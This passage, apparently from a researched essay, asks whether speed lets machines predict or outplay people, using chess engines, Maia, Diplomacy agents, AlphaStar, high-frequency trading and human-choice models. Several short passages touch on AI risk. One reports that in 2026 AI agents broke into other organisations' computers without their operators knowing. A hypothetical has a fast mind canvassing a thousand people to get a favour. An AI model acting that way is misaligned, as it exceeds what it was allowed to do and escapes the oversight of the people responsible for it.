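1/(1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

A player rated 70 points above an opponent has an expected score of 60 per cent, and a player rated 400 points above has 91 per cent. Most of the studies below use games from Lichess, a free chess site. The average rating there is about 1,500, and a player rated 2,500 is stronger than more than 99 per cent of the others.

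Tests with the program Crafty suggested that doubling a chess program's speed adds about 80 Elo points, while figures from a Swedish rating list suggested 35. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, says such differences probably arise because some experiments played a program against a faster copy of itself. Two copies have the same weaknesses, so the faster one finds everything the slower one finds and a little more. The same extra depth may help less against a different program.

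The gain also shrinks as programs get faster. In one test of the 2016 version of Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess program, a doubling added less than 70 points once the program was examining about a million positions a move. For Houdini, a rival program, the gain fell below 70 points at about four million. Blass goes further in a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, and claims that the best programs now gain almost nothing from a doubling. Blass did not measure this, but it is plausible. If perfect play leads to a draw, two nearly perfect programs will draw most of their games however fast either one runs, and their ratings will stop rising because chess is too easy for them.

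### Faster machines and better programs

Chess programs improved for decades while computers were also getting faster, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best rating rose along a nearly straight line. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress and came partly from new hardware and partly from better software. Separating the effects of hardware and software requires running old and new programs on the same machine.

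Crafty's programmer did this with two versions written 15 years apart, and the newer one was 360 points stronger. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* compares this gain with the gain from faster hardware. A thousand-fold increase in speed is ten doublings, which would add 800 points at 80 points per doubling. By this estimate, about two-thirds of Crafty's progress came from faster computers.

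The results for Stockfish show a larger contribution from software. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* found that the 2016 version still had a rating of about 3,000 when limited to the speed of a desktop PC from 1997, the year Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. The paper estimates that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 PC. Better software had thus made up for having 100 to 1,000 times less computing power.

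AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, showed how much a chess program could gain by judging positions better. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, training a neural network to estimate who was winning and which moves were worth considering. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although some critics later objected to the conditions.

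Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions as AlphaZero, which by the rule of six would be worth almost four half-moves. AlphaZero overcame that by searching fewer, better-chosen lines and judging them more accurately. But its deep neural network did far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish's formula did, so the match doesn't show that AlphaZero won with a slower computer.

A more recent comparison controls for this better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a new neural network of about the same size as its old one. The new network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns how squares relate, for example along a bishop's diagonal. It made Leela more than 100 points stronger at each of three time limits. By comparison, fourteen months of work on Stockfish, between versions 16 and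 17, had added about 46 points.

They also tested the networks without any look-ahead, with each playing the move it rated most highly. The new network scored 2,374 on their scale and the old one 2,096, even though the new one needed about 40 per cent less arithmetic per move. They then let the new network evaluate the position after every legal move, which took about twenty times as much arithmetic and added another 92 points. The new design's 278-point lead over the old one was about three times the gain from this extra computing.

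### When more search stops changing the move

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn used chess to argue that extra computing brings diminishing returns. He had Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves, which gave him 100 different positions. Stockfish then chose a move in each position with a limited search budget, which Guinn doubled repeatedly. He compared the chosen moves with a "gold standard", the three best moves according to a search of 2<sup>34</sup> (about 17 billion) positions, which took around four hours.

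Agreement with the gold standard rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to choose a gold-standard move after examining 2<sup>23</sup> positions (about eight million) as after examining 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion). Guinn also found that, beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the number examined changed Stockfish's move in only 5 per cent of cases.

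Stockfish is both the player and the judge in this experiment, so if it misjudges some kind of position at every depth, the short and long searches will agree on the same bad move. The judge also had only sixteen times the budget of the billion-position search, which by the rule of six lets it search only about one and a half half-moves deeper. Because any of three moves is accepted, a program that improves from the third-best move to the best one gets no credit. And with 100 positions, a gain of two or three percentage points could easily go undetected.

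Going from eight million to a billion positions takes seven doublings. If each doubling changed Stockfish's move in 5 per cent of cases, its final move could have been different in as many as 30 per cent of cases. Yet its agreement with the gold standard did not improve. Many of those changes were probably between moves that are about equally good.

Guinn notes that a player who finds a better move than his opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of the games. In a 40-move game, that means two better moves. A 60 per cent score corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points, within the range people used to report for a doubling of speed. So the number of changed moves can stay small and constant while the winning margin keeps growing. The flat curve therefore supports diminishing returns in choosing a single move, but it is weak support for Guinn's conclusion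 that much faster machines would be only marginally better at planning.

### Predicting the move a person will make

None of these measurements involves predicting people, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested chess programs on directly in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They took Lichess games between players of similar rating and sorted them by rating into nine groups, from 1,100 to 1,900, with 10,000 games in each. They removed the first ten half-moves of every game, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. About half a million positions remained in each group. For each position, a program had to name the move the person had played.

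They tested Stockfish at depths from 1 to 15 half-moves, and several versions of Leela at different stages of training. They also built their own program, Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela and doesn't look ahead at all. Leela learns from games against itself, whereas Maia learned from 12 million human games at each skill level to predict the human's next move instead of the best one.

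| Program | Moves of 1,900-rated players predicted |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 half-move deep | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 half-moves deep | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, 9 half-moves deep | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, 11 half-moves deep | 40.6% |
| Stockfish, 15 half-moves deep | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1,900-rated players | 52.9% |

Searching 15 half-moves deep instead of 11 takes about a thousand times more work by the rule of six, though the true factor is probably smaller because Stockfish skips so many unpromising lines. The deeper version plays much better chess, but it predicted people's moves only half a percentage point better. Searching five half-moves deep instead of one made the predictions worse.

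Of the Stockfish versions, the deepest and strongest is the best at predicting even weak players, because people try to play good moves and often succeed. But two very strong programs don't predict each other well. Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest Leela chose the same move only 47 per cent of the time, whereas any two versions of Maia agreed at least 65 per cent of the time. A position often has several good moves, and finding one doesn't reveal which one another player will pick.

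Each version of Maia predicted best for players near the level it had learned from, and was less accurate for stronger or weaker players. Stockfish, however far its search was limited, predicted 1,900-rated players better than 1,100-rated ones, so a shallower search weakens its play without making its moves resemble a weak player's. Maia was better even at predicting blunders, which are moves that seriously damage the player's chances and that a strong program rejects.

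When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia a small look-ahead search of ten trial lines, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. More trial lines made no further difference. Showing Maia each player's previous six moves raised its accuracy by about 3 points, presumably because recent moves reveal what a player is planning.

Maia was the best predictor in the test but far from the best player. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the version of Maia trained on players rated 1,900 to 1,999 plays worse than those players, except in the fastest games. Stockfish would beat it easily but is worse at predicting what a 1,900-rated player will do.

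### When search improves the prediction

Looking ahead can sometimes improve predictions of people. Jacob and colleagues gave the same Maia a search of 50 trial lines and varied how closely the search had to follow Maia's predictions of human moves. At the best setting, accuracy on players rated 1,900 rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. When the search was too loosely constrained, accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent. For players rated 1,100, the best setting added only 0.2 points and the loosest lowered accuracy by almost 4. The drop in accuracy in the 2020 study may therefore have come from a search that strayed too far from how humans play.

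Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, made a chess program's search more like a person's. The program, Allie, learned from 91 million games to predict both a person's next move and how long the person would think about it. It searched more in positions where it predicted the person would think for a long time. Versions of Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

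Against opponents rated about 2,500, Allie performed like a 2,136-rated player without search and a 2,528-rated player with it, a gain of almost 400 points. But across all test positions, search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent, and the version with search predicted moves better only for players rated 2,300 or more.

Monroe and colleagues then used their new design for a third generation of Maia and tested it on Allie's 884,049 positions. The table includes GPT-3.5, an older language model not designed to play chess. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their number gives a rough idea of its size.

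| Program | Parameters | Look-ahead | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | No | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

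The smallest Maia-3 comes within half a point of Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters. Making Maia-3 sixteen times larger added 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that doubling the size of their model helped little, which they attributed to a shortage of human games to learn from. Simple counting can also work to some extent. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes models that, like the arrow-key oracle, look up what usually follows a short run of moves, with separate records for each skill level. Their accuracy dropped around the 50th half-move, when players have left the familiar openings.

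The clearest evidence that search helps predict human moves comes from the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) adds Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead, to Maia-3, which predicts what people will play. Maia-3 lists the 16 moves a person is most likely to make, Stockfish evaluates each of them, and a small network trained on human games then adjusts the probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3,000, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. For players rated 2,500 to 2,800, the gain was no more than about 0.2 percentage points. Carlson used no search for players rated below 2,500.

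Carlson also trained two copies of the network on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The copy without them was hardly better than Maia-3 alone, so the improvement came from the search. The improvement was greatest in positions where Maia-3's first guess was a tactical mistake that the human saw and avoided. Deepening the search from 14 half-moves to 21 made almost no difference for players rated 2,800 to 3,000 and a small difference for players rated above 3,000.

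Between 76 and 98 per cent of the original data for ratings above 3,000 came from accounts that Lichess labels as computer programs or has flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed those accounts, but any remaining players who secretly used a program would still make Stockfish look like a good predictor of humans. Go provides some reassurance, because search improved predictions of professional players about as much in games from 2014 and 2015, mostly before programs could beat professionals, as in games from 2025. Search gave no real improvement for amateurs.

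The pattern makes sense if search helps to the extent that the person being predicted also searches. A grandmaster won't play a natural move if he sees that it loses a knight in three moves, so a machine has to calculate that far ahead to predict his choice. A beginner often plays the natural move and loses the knight. To predict the beginner, a machine needs information about what he is likely to overlook, which it can't get by calculating the best move.

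More data about the individual can also help. Carlson cites earlier work in which adapting Maia to one player's games added 4 to 5 percentage points, which for most players is a much larger gain than anyone has obtained from search. The adaptation required at least 5,000 games by that player and didn't work with about 1,000.

These tests compare programs with one another. They do not show that Maia or Allie predicts moves better than people do, because nobody in these studies asked coaches or regular opponents to guess the same moves. The highest achievable score is also unknown. Two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position, and one person may play different moves on different days, so a predictor given only the board, the recent moves and the ratings must miss some of the remaining 43 per cent.

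### Winning without knowing the reply

How can Stockfish beat people so reliably if it names their next move less than half the time? It looks for a move that works against every reply. In symbols, it chooses its move *a* to reach

max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*b*</sub> *v*(*a*, *b*),

where *b* is the opponent's reply and *v* is how good the resulting position is for Stockfish. For each move it finds the most damaging reply, and then it picks the move whose most damaging reply does the least harm.

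Suppose Stockfish has two moves to choose from. After a quiet move, the best reply leaves Stockfish two pawns ahead, and any other reply leaves it five ahead. After a trap, the best reply leaves it three pawns behind, but any other leaves it nine ahead. Stockfish plays the quiet move, which leaves it at least two pawns ahead whatever the reply. It never has to estimate how likely each reply is, and if the opponent plays one it didn't expect, Stockfish usually ends up in a better position than it had calculated.

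A player who could predict the opponent might prefer the trap. If the opponent fails to find the best reply with probability *p*, the trap is worth 9*p* − 3(1 − *p*) pawns on average and the quiet move is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The trap is better when *p* is more than five-ninths, or about 56 per cent. So predicting people has some value even in chess, especially for a player who is losing and needs the opponent to make a mistake. A program that is already much stronger than its opponent doesn't need to predict it. The guarantee depends on how accurately the program evaluates positions, which more speed and better software can improve.

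In matching pennies, a player who chooses by tossing a coin is similarly guaranteed to break even on average, whereas a stronger player in chess is guaranteed to win.

The same distinction applies to a person watching a machine. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that we can't predict Stockfish's individual moves unless we play at least as well as it does, but we can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, a superintelligence's individual actions might be hard to predict even if their results are easy to predict. The argument is sound for a contest between two unequal players. It also means that the machine's victory is no evidence that it foresaw what its opponent would do.

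### Diplomacy, where a plan depends on other people

The guarantee depends on two features of chess. The game has only two players, and whatever one gains the other loses. Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, has neither feature. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling more than half. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Players can rarely take a defended territory alone, so they need allies, who may betray them.

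Planning for the worst case is useless in Diplomacy. If the six other players all attack together, almost every plan fails, so a player can't use that case to distinguish good plans from bad ones. The player has to judge who is likely to help and who is likely to attack.

In "no-press" Diplomacy, players can't talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without any human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full seven-player game it played poorly with agents other than copies of itself.

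Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with self-driving cars at a four-way stop. Cars that had practised only with one another could settle on any rule for who goes first, and it would work until they met human drivers who followed a different one. Similarly, DORA's copies could develop their own conventions about when to support a neighbour. More practice with one another, or a faster computer, would make them better at following those conventions but give them no evidence about the conventions people use.

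Other agents began with human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on more than 150,000 of them, then trained a second version further through self-play. Both beat the earlier bots, which followed hand-written rules. But like Maia, a pure imitator tends to be weaker than the experts it copies, because it reproduces the typical choice without the planning behind it.

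Jacob and colleagues combined imitation with planning. Their method gives each player a goal with two parts,

*U* = *u* − λ*D*,

where *u* is the expected result in the game, *D* measures how far the player's choices depart from a model of human play, and λ sets how much departures cost. The solution takes the probability that the human model gives each action and multiplies it by e<sup>*u*/λ</sup>, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

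For example, suppose that people hold their position nine times out of ten and attack once, and that attacking is worth one point more. With λ at 10, the method attacks 11 per cent of the time, almost the same as people do. With λ at 1, it attacks 23 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.2, 94 per cent. The lower λ is, the more the agent follows its own calculations instead of imitating people. The method models all the players this way, so the agent expects the others to play roughly as humans do, with some sense of their own interests.

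The standard planning algorithms, which leave out the human model, predicted the moves of expert Diplomacy players poorly. The new method predicted them as accurately as pure imitation did, and it played much better. Later agents also used this idea during training. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two of these agents came first and third in the final ratings.

Cicero, which researchers at Meta presented in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing between turns. It used the board and the conversation to predict what each other player would do, again with planning tied to a model of human play. It then chose its own orders based on those predictions and wrote messages that fitted its plans. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

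## StarCraft and stock trading: acting before people can respond

In chess and Diplomacy, a player who thinks faster still gets no more turns than anyone else. The computer game StarCraft II and stock exchanges have no turns, so a faster player or trader can act several times before a slower one responds. This reduces the need to predict what an opponent will do next, because the faster side has time to see the move and respond to it.

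### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. They have to run an economy while steering dozens of units in battle. A player with good control can beat a larger army, for example by pulling damaged units out of range just before they die. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), where an action is a command such as selecting a group of soldiers or ordering it to attack.

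In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. TLO was not playing the army he specialises in, but MaNa was playing his, and was among the ten strongest players in the world with it. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019 in *AlphaStar* (2019) and credited them to better decisions, not to faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 ms on average to respond to what it saw.

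Those averages were misleading. Five days later DeepMind explained in a note that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Rick Korzekwa (2019) reviewed the recordings in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 APM over five seconds and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa hit his peak early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar hit its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. Korzekwa also played two games himself. He averaged 130 APM in one, which was full of pointless clicks, and 50 in the other, but did about equally well in both.

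He then looked at combat separately, using 15 recordings of games between professionals.

| Fastest five seconds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, common peaks | 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat, common peaks | 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, lowest peak in a win | Just under 500 |

A player gives about 42 commands in five seconds at 500 actions per minute (APM) and about 29 at 350 APM, and some of a human's commands are wasted clicks or misses. Korzekwa found 14 bursts in which AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat, and he found no professional who had clearly exceeded 400 to 450. He thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he is confident only that speed substantially influenced the result. He judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle, and he says he is not an expert on the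 game.

Other counts are higher. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who found rates above 1,000 APM for five seconds and above 1,500 for fractions of a second. Part of the gap may come from the counting, because the game's own counter can register one of AlphaStar's actions as up to three. According to Boing Boing, Pietikäinen suspects that AlphaStar learned to click uselessly from the human games it trained on, that DeepMind had to loosen the speed limit to allow for this, and that AlphaStar then used the extra clicks productively in battle. His guess about DeepMind's reasons would explain how a limit based on human averages allowed bursts that no human could match.

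AlphaStar also saw every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. MaNa won a live game in January against a version that had to use a camera. That version had trained for half as long as the ones that had beaten him, so his win doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

### The slower AlphaStar

DeepMind published a new version in *Nature* that October. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, and made it view the game through a camera. It took about 110 ms to turn an observation into an action. It also set in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 ms later but sometimes several seconds later, so it could be slow to detect something unexpected. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), TLO, who had helped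 to set the limits, said its control was precise but did not feel superhuman. Korzekwa looked at games that players believed they had played against this version and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, which came outside combat.

The slower AlphaStar played anonymously on the official server and was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three armies it used. That put it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players in Europe and at the level of the Grandmaster league, which is open only to the top 200 players in each region.

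AlphaStar therefore didn't need bursts of superhuman speed to beat almost everyone. An earlier version, which had only learned to imitate human games, rated above 84 per cent of players. After 44 days of training against other versions of itself, the program rated above 99.8 per cent. It improved by learning to play better, not by running on a faster processor.

But the slower version did not repeat the five-nil win over a top professional. Korzekwa estimated that it would not have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO, and MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. The two versions also differed in their training, their view of the map and the armies they could use, so we can't attribute the drop in results to speed alone. Good strategy was probably enough to reach the top fraction of a per cent of players, and speed probably helped the faster version beat top professionals.

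Vinyals and colleagues also varied the speed limit by itself, in a simpler setting with one map and one army. Agents trained with a lower limit played much worse. To the researchers' surprise, agents trained with a higher limit also played worse. They suggest that an agent allowed more actions may practise fine control of its units instead of learning a variety of strategies. The test shows that more speed during training can produce a worse player, but it doesn't show that extra actions would hurt an agent that had already learned to play well.

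AlphaStar won all these games without explicitly forecasting its opponents' moves. Its network chooses each action directly from what it has seen, without simulating what the other player might do. It may have learned some expectations about opponents from 971,000 recorded human games, but nobody measured how good those expectations were. After losing, MaNa said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. His expectations about how people respond were less useful against a machine.

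### Races to an out-of-date price

StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 ms, and nothing happens between them, which limits what a still faster player could gain. Stock exchanges handle messages in millionths of a second. The simplest way to profit from that is latency arbitrage, where "latency" means delay. With invented prices, it works like this:

1. A market maker, a firm that earns its living by always being ready to buy and sell, offers shares in a company at £10.01 on exchange B.
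2. Heavy buying pushes the price of the same shares on exchange A up to £10.03.
3. The offer at £10.01 is now out of date. The market maker sends exchange B a message to cancel it, and several fast traders send messages to buy at that price.
4. Exchange B deals with the messages in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message comes first, the buyer gets the shares for 2p less than they are now worth, at the market maker's expense. The other traders' messages fail.

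Everyone in the race has seen the same price change on exchange A and expects the same thing to happen on exchange B. The winner knows no more than the losers and, like the robot hand that watches a player's fingers, responds to something that has already begun.

Economists had trouble counting these races because ordinary market records show only the orders that succeed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages. They covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and all the stocks in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies.

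Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for a stock among the hundred largest, or roughly 500 per trading day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. At least 500 races of that length could run one after another between two firings of a neuron at its peak rate. People write the programs that race but are too slow to take part themselves.

The average race is worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. But races make up about a fifth of all trading, so these small amounts add up. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act like a tax of half a basis point on trading, or £5 on every £100,000. Market rules that ended races would make it 17 per cent cheaper for investors to trade at short notice. The researchers put the worldwide total for stock markets at about $5 billion a year, a rougher figure because it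 extends results from London to other markets.

Under one such rule, the exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second and then carry them all out together. This works like writing choices on cards in rock-paper-scissors. A trader who could predict prices would still make money, but being a few millionths of a second faster would bring almost no gain.

### Trading ahead of other people's orders

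Some fast traders do seem to predict what others will do. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares. A single order that size would push the price up, so the fund's program buys 1,000 shares at a time over several hours. A trader who recognises the pattern after the first few purchases can buy before the rest arrive and sell at a higher price later. The fund has not yet sent the later orders when the trader acts, so the trader is predicting them.

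In *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, Nicholas Hirschey (2021) looked for this behaviour in records from the American exchange Nasdaq that identified the trades of individual high-frequency firms. When those firms bought a stock aggressively, meaning they accepted the asking price instead of waiting for a better one, other investors tended to buy it aggressively soon afterwards. The same was true of selling. The effect was stronger when other investors would have found it harder to disguise their orders.

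Fast firms could produce this result without predicting people. If they buy first when good news comes out, everyone else's orders will follow theirs. Hirschey tested this explanation, along with the possibility that slower investors were simply chasing price trends, and found that neither explained the results. He also found that some high-frequency firms' trades consistently predicted other investors' orders better than other high-frequency firms' trades did. All these firms had computers far faster than any human trader, so their speed advantage over people can't explain the differences between them. The best predictors may also have been the fastest firms in the group, but it seems more likely that they were better at finding patterns in past orders.

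Speed still determines whether the prediction is useful. An analyst with the same records might find the fund's pattern overnight and be right about every order, but by then the fund would have finished buying. A fast firm can find the pattern and trade on it while most of the orders are still to come.

Hirschey's evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that fast machines foresee human actions. On average, the firms correctly predicted the direction in which many investors would trade, which is much easier than predicting what one person will do. Many of the orders came from programs carrying out decisions people had already made, and such programs are more regular than people. Hirschey also did not compare the firms with human forecasters who had the same records and enough time to study them. Investors can defend themselves much as a player of matching pennies can, by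 randomly varying the size and timing of their orders, though a fund that must buy 500,000 shares by Friday can't hide all of its buying.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the American stock and futures regulators traced much of the fall to one investment firm's sale of about $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The firm's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

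High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. An automatic rule at the futures exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price stopped falling and began to climb. By the end of the episode, some individual shares had traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

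Economists still argue over how much the one sale was to blame. On any account, the programs did not need to foresee the crash to cause it. Each followed its own rule, and many firms switched their programs off when prices moved outside the range they had planned for. A person could not have stepped in during those 14 seconds, which were barely long enough to notice that something was wrong. An automatic rule stopped the fall, and people sorted out the consequences later.

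### What changes when only the computers speed up

Anders Sandberg (2018) argues in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that speed matters when some things get faster and others don't, because events then happen in a different order or a controller can keep up with something it couldn't follow before. If everything in the world sped up equally, he points out, nobody would notice.

Steering a boat illustrates the second case. Suppose a boat is 10 degrees off course, and at each step the helmsman turns it back by the error he last read. If his reading is up to date, he corrects the whole error at once. If it is one step old, he turns by 10 degrees, then by 10 degrees again because he hasn't yet seen the result, which leaves the boat 10 degrees off on the other side. He then makes the same mistake in the other direction, and so on forever. A faster instrument would fix this, and so would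 predicting where the boat will be when his correction takes effect.

Gains of this kind tend to come all at once, when a machine becomes fast enough to act in time. Airbag electronics must determine whether to inflate the bag within 15 to 30 ms of the start of a crash. They could do that by the early 1970s, and Sandberg says further speed has mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Japan's earthquake warning system detects the first tremors and stops trains before the main wave reaches them. Once the warning arrives early enough for trains to brake, a chip a million times faster would save few additional lives.

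The same change can take control away from people. Like the helmsman with the old reading, a person supervising a very fast system works from outdated information, and by the time he understands a problem it may have turned into a different one. In 2026, some operators learned only afterwards that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Sandberg warns that automatic brakes, like the one that ended the Flash Crash, stop only the kinds of trouble their designers described in advance and may give a false sense of security about the rest.

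Acting fast can also mean acting on less information. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and the price of oil jumped. Traders who paused to check whether a new war had started would have been too late, and once the price was moving, knowing whether there was a war was no longer enough to trade on. Sandberg concludes that in a world of fast computers, how soon a machine can make a good decision often depends on when the evidence arrives, not on how long the machine takes to think.

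### Slow experiments, machinery and people

Sandberg expects computing to become many orders of magnitude faster, but not communication, sensors or large machines. Messages already travel at close to the speed of light, or about 70 per cent of it in optical fibre. Sending a question from London to New York by the most direct fibre and getting an answer would take at least 53 ms, which would be like nearly 15 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. A camera that collects 1,000 particles of light in a thousandth of a second would collect only about one in a millionth of a second, which is not enough for a picture. Large machines also respond slowly, and moving a robot arm a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the kinetic energy.

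These limits are the basis of a common objection to Critch's comparison of people with plants. A machine that thinks ten million times faster than people would still have to wait for experiments, factories and human decisions, so it couldn't act ten million times faster. A rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how much the waiting costs. If a share *p* of a project speeds up by a factor *s* and the rest doesn't, the whole project speeds up by

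1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project needs nine years of thinking and one year of experiments. If the thinking were a million times faster, it would take about five minutes, but the experiments would still take a year. The project would finish in about a tenth of the time, and speeding up the thinking further would save less than five minutes.

Defenders of speed reply that a fast actor could shorten the slow steps by using its spare thinking time to design better experiments, replace some with simulations and run others side by side. If that cut the year of experiments to a month, the project would finish about 120 times sooner. This is a good reply, and it shows that the formula's answer holds only for a fixed plan of work. But running experiments side by side takes many more experiments when each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose there are ten stages and each experiment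 has two possible outcomes. A researcher who works through the stages in order does ten experiments, but one who wants all the answers in the time of one stage must prepare for every combination of results, which takes 1,023. The extra laboratories would cost money and take time to build, even if a fast mind could design them instantly.

People can also be the slow step. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant in any exchange sets the pace, so fast systems can work faster by dealing mostly with one another and limiting contact with people. A military drone performs worse if it has to wait for its pilot's approval, but the pilot needs that time to be morally responsible for the decision. The choice between speed and deliberation is starkest with nuclear weapons. Sandberg estimates that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a phone call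 between leaders, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

When a machine does need people, it can approach many of them at once. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's could hold a thousand conversations and give each as much thought as a person would. Suppose it needs a favour from one person, and each person it asks has an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of the thousand agrees is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.99 per cent, so the machine doesn't need to predict who will. A thousand copies running at human speed could do the same. The odds get worse if the people talk to each other and report the caller.

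The approach fails when the task depends on one particular person. If only one official can approve a request, a mind running a thousand times faster than hers has almost 17 minutes to think for every second she hesitates, but it can't get the approval until she decides.

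## Forecasting people's choices, lives and world events

A fast machine that needs an official's approval can't make her decide sooner, but it might try to predict her decision. Researchers have tested how well machines forecast people on three scales: choices that take seconds, the course of children's lives over years, and world events such as elections and wars, which depend on what many people do. In each case, a forecast can go wrong because the forecaster used the information poorly or because there was too little information for anyone to forecast accurately. Statisticians call the second kind of error irreducible error, which remains even after the best possible use of the available information.

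### Choices in psychology experiments

Psychologists normally build a separate model for each kind of experiment, such as one for gambling and another for memory. In *Centaur* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover them all with a single model. They collected records of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. They wrote out each session as plain text, with the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. Then they further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the text before it.

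The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the specialised models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

Before each prediction, Centaur receives all the choices the person has made so far in that session. It therefore has the same kind of evidence as Shannon's penny-matching machine, plus the instructions and whatever it has learned from tens of thousands of other people. Binz and colleagues compared it with other models, not with human forecasters, so the test shows progress in prediction but not that Centaur out-predicts people.

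Much of the criticism since then concerns a different claim, that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues make this claim partly because the model reproduces behaviour so well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating success at imitation as a sign that the model works as human thought does. The objection is reasonable, but it matters little for forecasting, because a model can predict without reproducing the underlying process, as the learned weather models do without equations of motion.

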